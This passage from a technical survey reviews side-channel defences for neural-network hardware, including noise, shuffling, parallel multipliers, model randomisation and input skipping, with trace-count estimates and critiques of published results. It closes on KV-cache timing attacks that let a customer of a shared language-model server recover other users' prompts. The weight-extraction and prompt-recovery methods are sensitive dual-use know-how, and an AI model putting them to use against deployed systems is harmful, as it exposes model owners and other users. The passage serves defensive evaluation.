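An attacker removes noise by averaging. Suppose that the part of the power signal that depends on the secret has variance $V_s$, and everything else has variance $V_n$. If the attacker's predictions match the secret part exactly, the squared correlation is $V_s/(V_s+V_n)$, and the earlier rule for trace counts becomes

$$n \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2} = 28\left(1+\frac{V_n}{V_s}\right)$$

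When the signal is weak, the number of traces an attacker needs grows in proportion to the noise variance. With noise variance 100 times the signal variance, the attacker needs about 2,800 traces, and doubling the noise variance raises this to about 5,600.

Making the random fluctuations ten times as large raises their variance a hundredfold, so the attacker needs a hundred times as many traces. Producing that much noise can take a lot of power. If a generator consists of many small circuits that switch independently, its noise variance grows only in proportion to their number, so it needs a hundred times as many circuits. Circuits that switch together produce more noise for the same power, but the attacker may recognise the large steps and subtract them.

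The noise also has to differ from run to run. A pattern that repeats exactly adds the same amount to every trace at a given moment, and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

Designers often combine noise with other defences. *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware* (2011) studied masking, shuffling and added noise on an FPGA running a cipher. Combinations of these defences raised the number of traces an attack needed from 10,000 to as many as 1.5 million. This result doesn't show what noise or shuffling would achieve without masking.

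### How shuffling changes the trace count

A neuron's total does not depend on the order in which the processor adds its products, so the program can change that order on every run. The attacker can still see where each multiplication happens in the trace, but no longer knows which weight that multiplication uses.

When $n$ multiplications run in random order, a given weight comes first in one run out of $n$ on average. For an attacker who looks only at the first position, the correlation therefore falls from $\rho$ to $\rho/n$. The number of traces the attacker needs is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so it rises by a factor of $n^2$.

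A better attack adds up the signal from all $n$ positions in each trace, so the sum always includes the weight the attacker wants. The sum also includes the signal and noise of the other positions, which makes its variance about $n$ times as large. The correlation falls only to $\rho/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of $n$. Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues give both reductions in correlation in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*. The table applies them to an attack that needs 2,800 traces without shuffling.

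| Shuffled positions | Traces, looking at one position | Traces, summing all positions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 720,000 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 28 million | 280,000 |
| 784 | 1.7 billion | 2.2 million |

At BarraCUDA's rate of 17 traces per second, collecting the traces in the last row would take the first attacker over three years and the second a day and a half. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues show that a statistical method that weights every possible position by its probability needs even fewer traces than summing.

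They also describe shuffling as a noise amplifier, not a noise generator. It multiplies the number of traces an attacker already needs because of the device's own noise. On a board so quiet that a single trace reveals each value, the attacker could work out the order from the values themselves, and shuffling would add little protection.

Some published estimates are far higher because they count possible orders instead of positions. *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) calculates that recovering the weights of one shuffled 64-weight neuron would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces per second, assuming that the attacker needs a trace for each of the 64! possible orders. But correlation power analysis targets one weight at a time, so only that weight's position matters, not the order of the other 63. The paper's attack on an unprotected implementation needed 100 traces.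 By the rules above, attacking the shuffled neuron would need about 410,000 traces, which would take about seven minutes at the same speed, or 6,400 with summing, which would take about six seconds.

These are rough estimates, and shuffling the neurons as well would raise them, but the experiments don't contradict them. Ganesan (2024), in *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, reports a test with 16 weights. Without shuffling, the attack succeeded with 30 traces. With shuffling, it failed with both 200 and 1,000. By these estimates, an attacker who looks at one position would need about 7,700 traces, so the failure at 1,000 is expected. An attacker who sums the positions would need about 480, but the thesis doesn't report trying that.

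### When the random order leaks

Shuffling offers no protection if the attacker can read the order. Most software shuffles with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which starts at the end of a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one at or before its position. To choose that item, the program draws a large random number, divides it by the number of items remaining and uses the remainder. For example, if seven items remain and the program draws 12, the remainder is 5.

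The division is the weak point because small processors such as the ARM Cortex-M0+ have no circuit for it. They perform it in software, with a running time and power signal that depend on both the random number being divided and the divisor. The attacker already knows the divisor because it counts down by one at each step. Ganesan trained classifiers to recognise the random number from the trace, and they identified it correctly every time, so a single trace was enough to reconstruct the order. The attacker can then put the pieces of each trace back in their original order and attack the network as if its operations had not been shuffled.

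*Make Shuffling Great Again* fixes this leak by disguising the number before the division. The program multiplies the number by a secret and adds a random multiple of the divisor. It then divides, keeps the remainder, and multiplies that by a second secret that undoes the first. With a divisor of 7, the secrets could be 3 and 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

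| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the random number 12 | 12 × 3 + 4 × 7 | 64 |
| Divide by 7 and keep the remainder | 64 = 9 × 7 + 1 | 1 |
| Undo the disguise | 1 × 5, modulo 7 | 5 |

The result is still 5, but the division handles only 64. The last multiplication uses doublings, additions and subtractions instead of another division. The published version of that routine contains conditional subtractions, so a programmer also has to make it run in constant time.

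The protected shuffle takes roughly two and a half to three and a half times as long as the ordinary one. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons takes 4% longer with the protected shuffle than with the ordinary one, and a layer with 1,000 of each takes 0.49% longer. The percentage falls because the program shuffles the inputs once and uses the same order for every neuron, so the multiplications grow much faster than the shuffling. The protected shuffle also needs extra memory for two arrays of secrets, each about as long as the largest layer.

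The test network had only seven inputs. By the rules above, an attacker who looks at one position needs 49 times as many traces as without shuffling, and one who sums over all the positions needs seven times as many. One version of the paper says the protected network was tested with 10,000 traces, and another says 50,000. The attack on the unprotected network needed a few hundred, so 10,000 may be too few for the first attacker. Either number would probably be enough for the second, but the paper reports no summing attack. The attack on the protected network did find the sign of the target weight, apparently because most of the products in the test were positive.

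The security argument also has a gap. *Make Shuffling Great Again* estimates that an attacker would have to try about 2⁴⁵ combinations of secrets for a layer with 20 inputs, but this assumes the attacker must guess all the secrets at once. The first swap alone decides which input the processor handles last, and it depends on one secret with eight possible values. The attacker could guess that secret, check it against the last multiplication, and go on to the next. In some runs the attacker needs no guess, because a remainder of 0 stays 0 whatever the secret is. This is a theoretical argument, not a measured attack. Drawing new secrets for every run would remove most of the problem but take more time.

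A simpler form of shuffling keeps the normal order but starts at a random place. For 16 operations, this gives 16 possible orders instead of about 21 trillion. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that this version can be as easy to attack as unprotected code, because an attacker who learns a little about the starting point can try all 16 orders.

### The cost in software and in hardware

Software shuffling can add much more overhead than the earlier figures of 4% and 0.49%. Ganesan simulated seven small models on a Cortex-M0+, and software shuffling made them 40% to 271% slower, and 101% slower on average. This version draws a new order for every neuron, so nearly every multiplication requires its own step of the shuffle, including a slow software division. Sharing one order across a layer avoids most of that work, but an attacker who discovers the order for one neuron then knows it for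 every neuron in the layer.

How the program follows the shuffled order also affects its speed. On an 8-bit microcontroller, Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues measured 2,739 clock cycles for an unprotected AES encryption. Looking up each operation's position in a shuffled list raised this to 30,202 cycles. Jumping between blocks of code in a random order allowed the same number of possible orders but took only 6,934 cycles.

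The Toronto group moved the shuffling into a small circuit inside the processor. The circuit is called BlackJack in the 2023 paper and FARO in the thesis. It divides the operations into 16 groups, each with a counter. At every step, a random number selects a group, and the circuit outputs that group's next operation. Because 16 is a power of two, four random bits can select a group directly, without division.

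| | Software shuffling | Hardware shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Added latency, average | 101% | 0.56% |
| Added latency, range | 40–271% | 0.14–1.17% |
| Added chip area | none | 2.46% |
| Added power | not reported separately | 3.28% |

The area and power figures include the random-number generator and are relative to a complete Cortex-M0+ chip. They come from design software, and the latencies come from a simulator. For the attack tests, Ganesan loaded precomputed operation orders into an ordinary processor. A formal analysis tool found no leaks in the shuffling circuit, but nobody in this work attacked a manufactured chip containing it.

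The circuit also shuffles less thoroughly than Fisher–Yates. Operations within each group always run in ascending order, so a neuron's first multiplication must use the first weight of one of the 16 groups. An attacker who looks only at the first position therefore has 16 candidate weights instead of 768. For those weights, the number of traces needed rises by a factor of at most 256, not 590,000. More groups would improve the shuffling but take more circuit area.

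A designer can also shuffle a single vulnerable step. *Shuffled-ArgMax* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) protects the loop that compares a network's final scores and picks the class with the highest one. On an unprotected microcontroller, the power trace revealed when the loop updated its maximum. Attackers used this timing to decide when to disturb the supply voltage, so that the network would output a class of their choice. The attack succeeded 56.92% of the time without protection and never with it.

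The defence runs a loop in random order, checks that the loop ran completely and calculates the answer a second time, so the result doesn't show how much the shuffling contributed. Wu and colleagues describe the added running time as small compared with a whole inference, but the abstract gives no figure. A small increase is plausible, since a digit recogniser has only ten scores to shuffle. The defence protects the answer from tampering but doesn't protect the weights.

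### Parallel hardware

Shuffling works only on operations that run one after another. A processor with one multiplier can compute each of 128 neurons at any of 128 positions in the sequence. An accelerator with eight multipliers computes them in 16 rounds, so each neuron has only 16 possible positions, and one that computes all 128 at once has no order to shuffle. Many accelerators also send the same input to all their multipliers in each cycle, which further restricts the possible orders.

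Parallel hardware also hides individual weights, because a power measurement covers the whole chip and mixes the signal from one multiplication with those from all the others happening at the same time. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured how many simultaneous multiplications it takes to defeat the attack. Each unit in their design multiplies the same input by a different weight and adds the product to its own total.

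In a simulation without measurement noise, the attack stopped working at about 15 units. On a real FPGA, with 100,000 traces for each configuration, it stopped working at eight. With a single unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover the weights, but the right guess had a correlation of about 0.79 and the best wrong one about 0.77, so a small disturbance could change which came first.

Unlike ordinary noise, this protection may hold even if an attacker collects more traces. All the units share one input, so their signals all vary with it, and averaging preserves the mixture. A wrong weight can match this combined signal better than any of the right ones. If the other units processed unrelated inputs, their signals would average out. Brosch and colleagues point to an earlier attack on an array of nine units that received different inputs, where repeated analysis did recover the weights.

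Brosch and colleagues' attacker guesses the weights of one unit at a time. An attacker who fitted the weights of all eight units to the combined signal might do better, so the failure doesn't prove that the signal contains too little information. The study also doesn't cover small electromagnetic probes, which pick up signals from only part of the chip. Brosch and colleagues estimate that a probe would have to isolate four or fewer units on this FPGA for the attack to work. BarraCUDA succeeded against a graphics processor, so parallelism doesn't always provide enough protection.

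A designer can use this effect by changing which of a convolution layer's multiplications run at the same time. In *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization*, Zhu, Lin and Zhou compare a layout that works filter by filter with one that multiplies a single input value by weights from several filters at once. On an FPGA, the average success rate of a weight-stealing attack fell from 97.13% with the first layout to 5.46% with the second.

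The average combines very different results for different networks. For the first layers of VGG-16 and MobileNet, with eight to 32 filters in parallel, the attack succeeded less than 4.5% of the time. On average, the correct weight ranked between 100th and 130th of 256 candidates, about where random guessing would put it. For LeNet-5, with only six filters in parallel, the attack succeeded about 24% of the time. This fits the threshold of eight that Brosch and colleagues found, although the two teams used different hardware.

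Zhu and colleagues report that their layout lets designers either use 83.64% fewer resources or improve timing by 83.01%. They compare it with both the original layout and a masked design, and it isn't clear which one these percentages refer to. The single-page paper doesn't state how many traces the attack used. Still, an accelerator that already multiplies each input by eight or more weights at once gets some protection against whole-chip power measurements without running slower.

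### Noise aimed at a learned attack

Some attackers run many models with known layers on a machine similar to the target, record a side-channel trace of each, and train a neural network to translate a trace into a list of layers. *AdvProtego*, by Yan, Chang and colleagues, defends against this with noise calculated to mislead the network, using the method that makes an image classifier mislabel a slightly altered picture.

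The defender trains their own version of the attacker's network and calculates how its error changes when the signal rises slightly at each moment. They then choose the additions to the signal that increase the error most, within the limits of the hardware. On an FPGA, the defence switches small oscillator circuits on and off to draw extra power. On a CPU, it calls the library functions that the attacker is watching for in the cache. On a GPU, it runs dummy programs that read and write memory.

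Yan and colleagues measure success with the layer error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the attacker's list, divided by the true number of layers.

| Platform and dataset | Best earlier noise defence in the comparison | AdvProtego |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA, handwritten digits | 95.4% | 144.1% |
| FPGA, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.1% | 128.3% |
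| CPU, larger photographs (ImageNet) | 61.8% | 137.2% |
| GPU, larger photographs (ImageNet) | 57.7% | 156.7% |

The rate can exceed 100% because the attacker's list may be longer than the true one. An attacker who submitted an empty list would score 100%, so a higher rate means the attacker would have done better without the trace. The improvement on handwritten digits therefore has little practical value, but on the CPU and GPU it could determine whether the attack works.

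A second mode steers the attacker towards an architecture that performs badly. When Yan and colleagues trained the stolen architectures, accuracy was 10 to 19 percentage points below the original's on the photograph datasets, but only 1.6 points below on handwritten digits, where most architectures do well.

On the FPGA, the noise circuits add 10.1% to the accelerator's lookup tables and 0.1% to its flip-flops. The percentages are low partly because the accelerator is large; the defence uses 8,251 lookup tables, about as many as masking added to BoMaNet, the small digit recogniser. Design software estimated the defence's power at under 1% of the total, but nobody measured it. Latency changed by −0.05% on the CPU and 0.09% on the GPU, both within normal variation, and accuracy didn't change. These figures cover only the protected model. The paper doesn't report how much energy and memory bandwidth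 the dummy work uses on the CPU and GPU.

AdvProtego protects a model's architecture but not its weights. It calculates one noise pattern that works across many traces. If that pattern repeats at the same moments on every run, it will cancel out in a correlation, and an attacker who already knows the architecture can attack the weights much as they could without the noise.

Yan and colleagues also tested attackers who try to clean up the traces. On the GPU, the best of three filters reduced the attacker's error rate from 157% to 89%. They call the improvement marginal, but it takes the attacker's results from worse than useless to slightly useful. On the FPGA, resizing the traces, reducing their precision and training the attack network with ordinary random noise also failed to defeat the defence.

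They don't report a test against an attacker who retrains on protected traces. An attacker who can obtain the same device or rent the same kind of server could install the defence on it, run models with known layers, and train on recordings that include the calculated noise. In image recognition, training on altered pictures is a standard way to make a classifier harder to mislead. The published error rates apply to attackers who trained on unprotected traces, so they may not hold for one who retrains.

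## Randomising the model itself, and the effect on accuracy

Noise circuits and shuffling leave a network's outputs unchanged. A designer can also make the network compute something slightly different on each run, by swapping its weights, skipping some of its inputs or adding small errors. This is possible because a classifier usually gives the same output after a small change. A cipher can't be randomised this way, because one wrong bit spoils the message. Even in a classifier, accuracy may fall, and the same image may get different outputs on different runs.

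### Several versions of each layer

Google's Edge TPU runs only the operations that its compiler supports, so a developer can't add masking or reorder its instructions, but does control the network. In *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI*, Dubey and Aysu (2025) proposed training several versions of a network and choosing one at random for each inference. Kurian and colleagues developed the method further in 2026.

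The simplest form of model randomisation picks one complete model at random for each inference. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained on the same images end up with different weights but similar accuracy. Picking a version separately for each layer gives more combinations. With two versions of each layer, two layers give four combinations and six layers give 64.

However, layers from separately trained models don't work together. One model might detect a loop with its third neuron and another with its fiftieth, so the second layer of one couldn't correctly use the output of the other's first layer. The versions therefore have to be trained together. For each small batch of training images, the program picks one version of every protected layer, runs the batch through that combination, and adjusts only the versions it picked. Over many batches, each version learns to work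 with every version of the neighbouring layers.

Nothing so far stops the versions from becoming nearly identical, which would make swapping them pointless. Kurian and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\,L_{\text{similarity}}$$

The task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.69 when it is 50%. The similarity term is larger when versions of the same layer resemble each other. A higher $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ makes the versions differ more but limits how much training can improve accuracy.

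### Choosing a version without a branch

The Edge TPU has no "if" instruction, so Dubey and Aysu built one out of ReLU. To choose between two values $x$ and $y$, the program takes a random number $r$ that is either 1 or −1 and computes

$$\text{ReLU}(r)\cdot x + \text{ReLU}(-r)\cdot y$$

The result is $x$ when $r$ is 1 and $y$ when $r$ is −1. The 2026 design instead uses a selector, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The chip runs the layer with every version of the weights, multiplies each result by its entry in the selector, and adds the products. If two versions output 7 and 4, the selector (0, 1) gives 0 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 4. The program also runs the versions in random order.

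The chip therefore computes every version of a layer but uses only one result. With two versions of both layers, the digit recogniser's inference time rose from 2.2 to 7.5 milliseconds, a factor of 3.4. Computing both versions would account for a factor of two, and selecting and reordering the weights presumably accounts for the rest. EfficientNet, with three versions of its first two layers, took 3.2 times as long.

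The selectors enter the chip as extra inputs, so they need a good source of random numbers outside it. An attacker who can read the selectors or hold them constant removes the protection. To copy a working model, an attacker also needs only one version of each layer, because training has made the versions interchangeable.

### What the scores mean in traces

Squaring the ratio of two leakage scores gives how many times more traces a tester needs to detect the leak. The table gives this figure for the peak scores that Kurian and colleagues report. The digit recogniser's scores come from 100,000 traces and the others from 20,000.

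| Network and layer | Score without protection | Score with protection | Traces needed, compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser, first layer | 155 | 152 | 1.04× |
| Digit recogniser, second layer | 312 | 101 | 9.5× |
| CIFAR-10 network, first convolution | 207 | 186 | 1.2× |
| CIFAR-10 network, second convolution | 542 | 280 | 3.7× |
| CIFAR-10 network, third convolution | 461 | 184 | 6.3× |
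| CIFAR-10 network, fourth convolution | 318 | 178 | 3.2× |
| CIFAR-10 network, fully connected layers | 272 | 20 | 185× |
| EfficientNet, first convolution | 511 | 146 | 12× |
| EfficientNet, second convolution | 285 | 146 | 3.8× |

Every protected layer still clearly fails the test. In two of the three networks, the first layer, where attacks on the weights begin, gains almost no protection. As noted earlier, Kurian and colleagues attribute this to the input. The same explanation should apply to EfficientNet, but its first-layer score fell by 71%, so the size of the effect depends on the network.

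EfficientNet's third layer has only one version, but its score still fell from 316 to 73. The layers before it now vary from run to run, so its inputs vary too.

Some of these reductions may come from the extra computation rather than the randomness. In 2025, Dubey and Aysu also measured a protected network with its random choices fixed. Its scores were lower than the plain network's, and turning the randomness on roughly halved them. Halving a score quadruples the number of traces needed. The 2026 comparisons use the plain network as their baseline, so they combine both effects.

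### More versions add little

Kurian and colleagues state that overhead grows linearly with the number of versions while security improves quadratically, but their formula for the leakage score doesn't support this.

The formula follows from what the leakage test measures. Suppose that two versions of a layer produce signals $L_a$ and $L_b$ for the same fixed input. Choosing between them at random adds $(L_a-L_b)^2/4$ to the variance of the fixed set, which lowers the score. For $V$ versions whose weights are at least a distance $d$ apart, Kurian and colleagues derive

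$$t \le \frac{K}{\sqrt{A\,\frac{V-1}{V}\,d^2 + B}}$$

Here $K$ is the difference between the averages, $B$ is the noise that is there anyway, and $A$ describes how strongly differences in the weights show up in the signal. The formula squares the distance, but it depends on the number of versions, $V$, only through $(V-1)/V$. That term is 0.5 for two versions and 0.875 for eight, which is 1.75 times as large.

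Two measurements are enough to calculate the constants. The table uses the second-layer scores of 312 and 101 and assumes that the distance between versions stays the same.

| Versions | Times the chip computes the layer | Predicted score | Traces needed, compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 312 | 1× |
| 2 | 2 | 101 | 9.5× |
| 4 | 4 | 84 | 14× |
| 8 | 8 | 78 | 16× |

Going from two versions to eight quadruples the work and raises the number of traces by about two thirds. Even an unlimited number of versions would reach only 18 times. In practice the gain is smaller, because the versions of this small layer became more similar as their number grew.

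As with shuffling, the gain can be quadratic only against an attacker who looks at a single moment in the trace. The chip runs every version in every inference, so an attacker who adds up the signals from every moment the layer runs needs only about $V$ times as many traces. Resistance would then grow at the same rate as the chip's work. This is a rough estimate for a first layer with known inputs, and the published leakage scores don't test it.

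The formula also does not guarantee that distant versions leak differently. Its derivation uses distance to set a maximum difference between their signals, but a guarantee would need a minimum. Two versions can be far apart and still leak identically if they differ only in weights that multiply black pixels. If those pixels are black in every image, training can push the weights apart freely because they never affect the answer.

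Versions that are further apart may even help an attacker, because they produce more distinct signals. Someone who feeds in the same image repeatedly may be able to sort the traces by version and attack each group separately. The leakage test would miss this because it doesn't sort its traces.

### The accuracy of interchangeable layers

Dubey and Aysu measured accuracy on handwritten digits for both ways of choosing versions.

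| Network | Ordinary training | Random choice of model | Random choice for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 91.98% | 91.24% | 91.52% |
| Two layers | 97.35% | 97.29% | 95.89% |
| Three layers | 97.68% | 97.47% | 96.30% |

Choosing a complete model lowers accuracy very little. Choosing layer by layer lowers it by about 1.4 percentage points in the deeper networks, which raises the number of misread digits by more than half. Dubey and Aysu explain that each version learns from only part of the training data, and they expect longer training to help. In the one-layer network, the two methods make the same choice at inference, so the 0.28-point gap between them roughly indicates how much accuracy varies with training alone.

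EfficientNet's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but only two of its layers were protected, with a mild $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ of 0.3. The digit recogniser used eight versions and a $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ of 12,500 in the configuration that brought its second layer close to the 4.5 threshold, in a test with only 20,000 traces.

Kurian and colleagues don't list an accuracy for that configuration, saying only that the loss is below 1% in most settings. A push for diversity about 40,000 times as strong could well reduce accuracy by more, so a buyer should ask for the accuracy figure before relying on the low score.

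### Skipping inputs at random

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) randomises the input instead of the weights. Before each multiplication in the first layer, the program checks a random bit and may skip the pixel. Each skip makes all later multiplications happen earlier and changes the running total. An ordinary correlation attack depends on predicting both. Only the first layer is protected, because attacks on the weights start there.

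Skipping pixels blindly lowers accuracy. MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, recognised 93.15% of the CIFAR-10 photographs with all the pixels and about 88.2% with a random half of them. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a map of the most important pixels. The program always processes those and skips only among the rest. If it processes a share $p$ of all pixels and a share $q$ is important, it processes each unimportant pixel with probability

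$$\frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

With $p$ = 0.7 and $q$ = 0.4, this is one half. The paper reports accuracy losses relative to the original accuracy, and the table converts these losses into absolute accuracies. Both kinds of skipping leave 70% of the pixels to be processed.

| Network | All pixels | Random skipping | Skipping with the map | Added time with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 93.2% | 89.9% | 91.5% | 0.61% |
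| DenseNet121 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 91.5% | 0.58% |
| GoogleNet | 92.8% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 2.23% |

The map recovers about half of the lost accuracy in the first two networks and a quarter in GoogleNet. MobileNetV2 still makes nearly a quarter more mistakes than it did without protection.

The added time is small because the first layer is a tiny part of these networks. The layer itself takes nearly three times as many cycles per multiplication, 17.5 instead of 6, by the counts that Ding and colleagues give for their microcontroller. Most of the extra cycles are spent looking up the map and checking the random bits. A small digit recogniser does most of its work in the first layer, so it could slow down almost as much. Ding and colleagues compare their overhead with 127% for masking, but that figure is for MaskedNet, which protects a complete network.

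### How much skipping should slow an attack

The security estimate assumes an attacker who predicts one sequence of skipped and processed pixels. If the program skips each pixel half the time, the sequence that leads to the $j$-th weight occurs once in $2^j$ runs, so the attacker needs $4^j$ times as many traces. Measurements on a microcontroller agreed well with the general formula.

Ding and colleagues also considered a stronger attacker, who uses every sequence in which the weight appears at the same moment. They gave a formula for the minimum protection the defence would provide against this attacker. The table gives the results of both formulas when the defence skips half of all pixels.

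| Position of the weight | Extra traces, one sequence | Extra traces, all sequences combined |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1,024× | 28× |
| 10th | 1 million× | 66× |
| 20th | 1 trillion× | 129× |
| 160th | over 10⁹⁶× | 1,000× |

The last column is roughly $2\pi j$, so protection against this attacker grows linearly, not exponentially, with the weight's position. Ding and colleagues considered the attack theoretical, because combining predictions for so many sequences is hard. They also pointed out that most of MobileNetV2's 864 first-layer weights would still each require over 1,000 times as many traces to recover. Neither calculation covers an attacker who can see which pixels the program skipped.

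### How the accuracy safeguard exposed the weights

In January 2026, Casalino and colleagues showed that an attacker can see this. They sorted the patterns in each trace and kept only the parts where the program processed important pixels. Their test network had five neurons in its first layer, each with 32 inputs, and they used 50,000 traces to attack weights near the start of each neuron.

| Version and attack | Weights recovered |
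|---|---|
| No protection, ordinary attack | 34 of 35 |
| MACPruning, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 important weights |
| MACPruning, attack with sorting | 24 of 25 important weights |

The defence worked against the attack it was designed to stop but did almost nothing against the improved sorting attack. The sorting attack missed only one important weight, which the ordinary attack also missed when there was no protection. It even recovered the ten unimportant weights among its targets, because on this processor a weight can still leak during the following multiplication. Casalino and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights when attacking each one, so a complete attack would have to avoid accumulating errors.

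Even without the branches that produced the recognisable patterns, anyone who can tell a skipped multiplication from a processed one could find the important pixels, because the program has to process them every time to preserve accuracy. An unimportant pixel with a 50% chance of being skipped has about a one-in-a-million chance of being processed in every one of 20 runs. For a 784-pixel image, 20 correctly read traces would almost certainly reveal exactly which pixels are important.

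The weights that matter most to accuracy thus appear in every trace, and only their timing varies. Once the attacker aligns the traces, these weights have little protection left. A convolution layer is probably even more vulnerable, because it applies the same few weights across the entire image. Each weight is multiplied by important pixels somewhere, so the attack should work on all of them.

The obvious repairs have drawbacks too:

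- Treating all pixels alike removes the map, but it costs more accuracy, and the attacker can still read the skips from the trace.
- Replacing each skipped multiplication with a dummy one makes the skips harder to see, but the program then saves no time by skipping.
- Computing a new map for each image means that the skips depend on the image. Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, attacked networks that skip work in this way. They trained a model to guess the network's answer from which parts of memory it read.

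### Adding layers that introduce small errors

A defender can also upset the attacker's predictions by changing the input slightly before it reaches the network. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2021), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add small "parasitic" convolutional networks that output almost exactly what they receive. They designed these to stop attackers from working out a model from its outputs, and report that the model's predictions stay mostly the same.

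*Parasite* (Chabanne, Danger and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea against electromagnetic attacks by changing the parasitic layers from run to run. An attacker who predicts the product of a weight and a known pixel will be slightly wrong, because the network multiplies the weight by an altered pixel. Errors in the recovered weights then grow from layer to layer.

The result depends heavily on the size of the alteration. The original MobileNetV2 network had an accuracy of 71.41%. In a simulated attack with 128 traces, the stolen copy had an accuracy of 12.9% at a noise setting of 0.1 and 71.41% at a setting of 0.01, even though its weights were not identical to the original's. The weaker setting therefore does not stop an attacker who only wants a working copy.

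The simulation gave the attacker perfect measurements, which makes the result at 0.1 more impressive, but 128 traces is very few. If the alterations are random and average out to zero, an attacker should be able to remove them by collecting more traces, as with other noise. The stronger setting also disturbs the protected network more. A designer would have to measure both the network's accuracy at the setting that ruins the stolen copy and the time the added layers take.

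### Disguising the architecture

ObfuNAS and NeurObfuscator protect a network's architecture instead of its weights. The owner changes the architecture so that the attacker recovers a misleading list of layers. According to Yan and colleagues, who designed the competing AdvProtego defence, the attacker's model lost only about 1% to 3% of its accuracy with ObfuNAS, while the owner's model lost about 1%. They also report that with NeurObfuscator, the attacker's model was sometimes 2.5% more accurate than it would have been without the defence.

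These results are weak because the disguised network must still perform well for its owner, so an attacker who copies its architecture and trains it on their own data also gets a good design. AdvProtego avoids this limit by changing only the signal, not the network. Disguising an architecture also requires redesigning or retraining each model, which a user who has only the finished model can't do.

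### Testing accuracy when the answers vary

An ordinary network gives the same answer to the same image every time, so one pass through the test images is enough to measure its accuracy. A randomised network needs several passes, and the average accuracy can hide important differences. The two networks below are invented.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Images it always classifies correctly | 96% | 92% |
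| Images it classifies correctly half the time | 0% | 8% |
| Images it always gets wrong | 4% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Images with one right and one wrong answer in two runs | 0% | 4% |
| Images with at least one wrong answer in ten runs | 4% | 8% |

If network B controls a door by recognising faces, a stranger whose face is a borderline case can keep trying until the door opens. Testers should therefore report how often two runs on the same image agree, and how many images get a wrong answer at least once.

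Evaluations of randomised models should also report the accuracy of the worst run. Kurian and colleagues give average accuracies over random choices of versions, but their networks have few enough combinations to test them all: four for the digit recogniser, nine for EfficientNet and 64 for the CIFAR-10 network. An average of 96% over four combinations could mean 98% for three of them and 90% for the fourth, so a quarter of all inferences would use a much less accurate network.

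MACPruning has too many skipping patterns to test them all, but a random sample can give an upper bound on the share that are unacceptable. If none of 300 random patterns brings accuracy below an acceptable level, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all patterns do.

Repeating the runs doesn't make up for a small set of test images. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 87%, the standard error is about 0.3 points, as large as the loss reported for EfficientNet. Comparing the protected and unprotected networks image by image gives a more precise result than comparing their average accuracies. The test should use the final model, after conversion to 8-bit numbers, because rounding may affect some versions of a layer more than others.

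The choice of images matters most for MACPruning. Its map favours the centre of the picture, where CIFAR-10 photographs usually show their subject. In images from a camera in a shop or a car, objects often appear near the edge of the frame, where the program would skip half of the pixels. Testers can check whether this lowers accuracy by shifting the test images to one side and measuring accuracy twice, once with the same map and once with skipping switched off.

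## Hiding cache timing in shared language-model servers

Stealing a model's weights usually requires a probe and physical access to the device, but learning what other customers have sent to a shared language-model server may require only an ordinary account and a clock. The server saves intermediate results and reuses them, so it responds faster to a prompt that begins like an earlier one, and an attacker can measure the difference over the network. Closing this leak mainly requires extra accelerator time, because the simplest defence makes the server repeat work it has already done.

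Defences against this leak don't change the model's answers, because they affect only whether the server reuses saved results, when it sends the reply, and how it divides the reply into packets.

### The key-value cache and prefix reuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to determine how much of each value to mix in. These keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in memory, in a key-value cache, instead of recomputing them at every step.

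A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once and use them for both. Reuse ends at the first difference, even if the prompts agree again later, because the keys and values of all later tokens depend on the token that differs.

The time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. Reusing a cached prefix shortens it, because the server must process the whole prompt before it starts to answer. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports times for a seven-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100. Caching cut the time to first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds with a 2,119-token prefix, and from 104.1 to 38.7 milliseconds with a 1,447-token prefix. These times come from the server's own counters,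 so they exclude the network delay that an attacker would have to average out.

### From a fast reply to someone else's prompt

An attacker guesses how another customer's prompt continues, sends the guess and times the reply. A fast reply means someone has recently sent the same text. The attacker then extends the guess and tries again. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that needed about 110 to 310 requests per recovered token.

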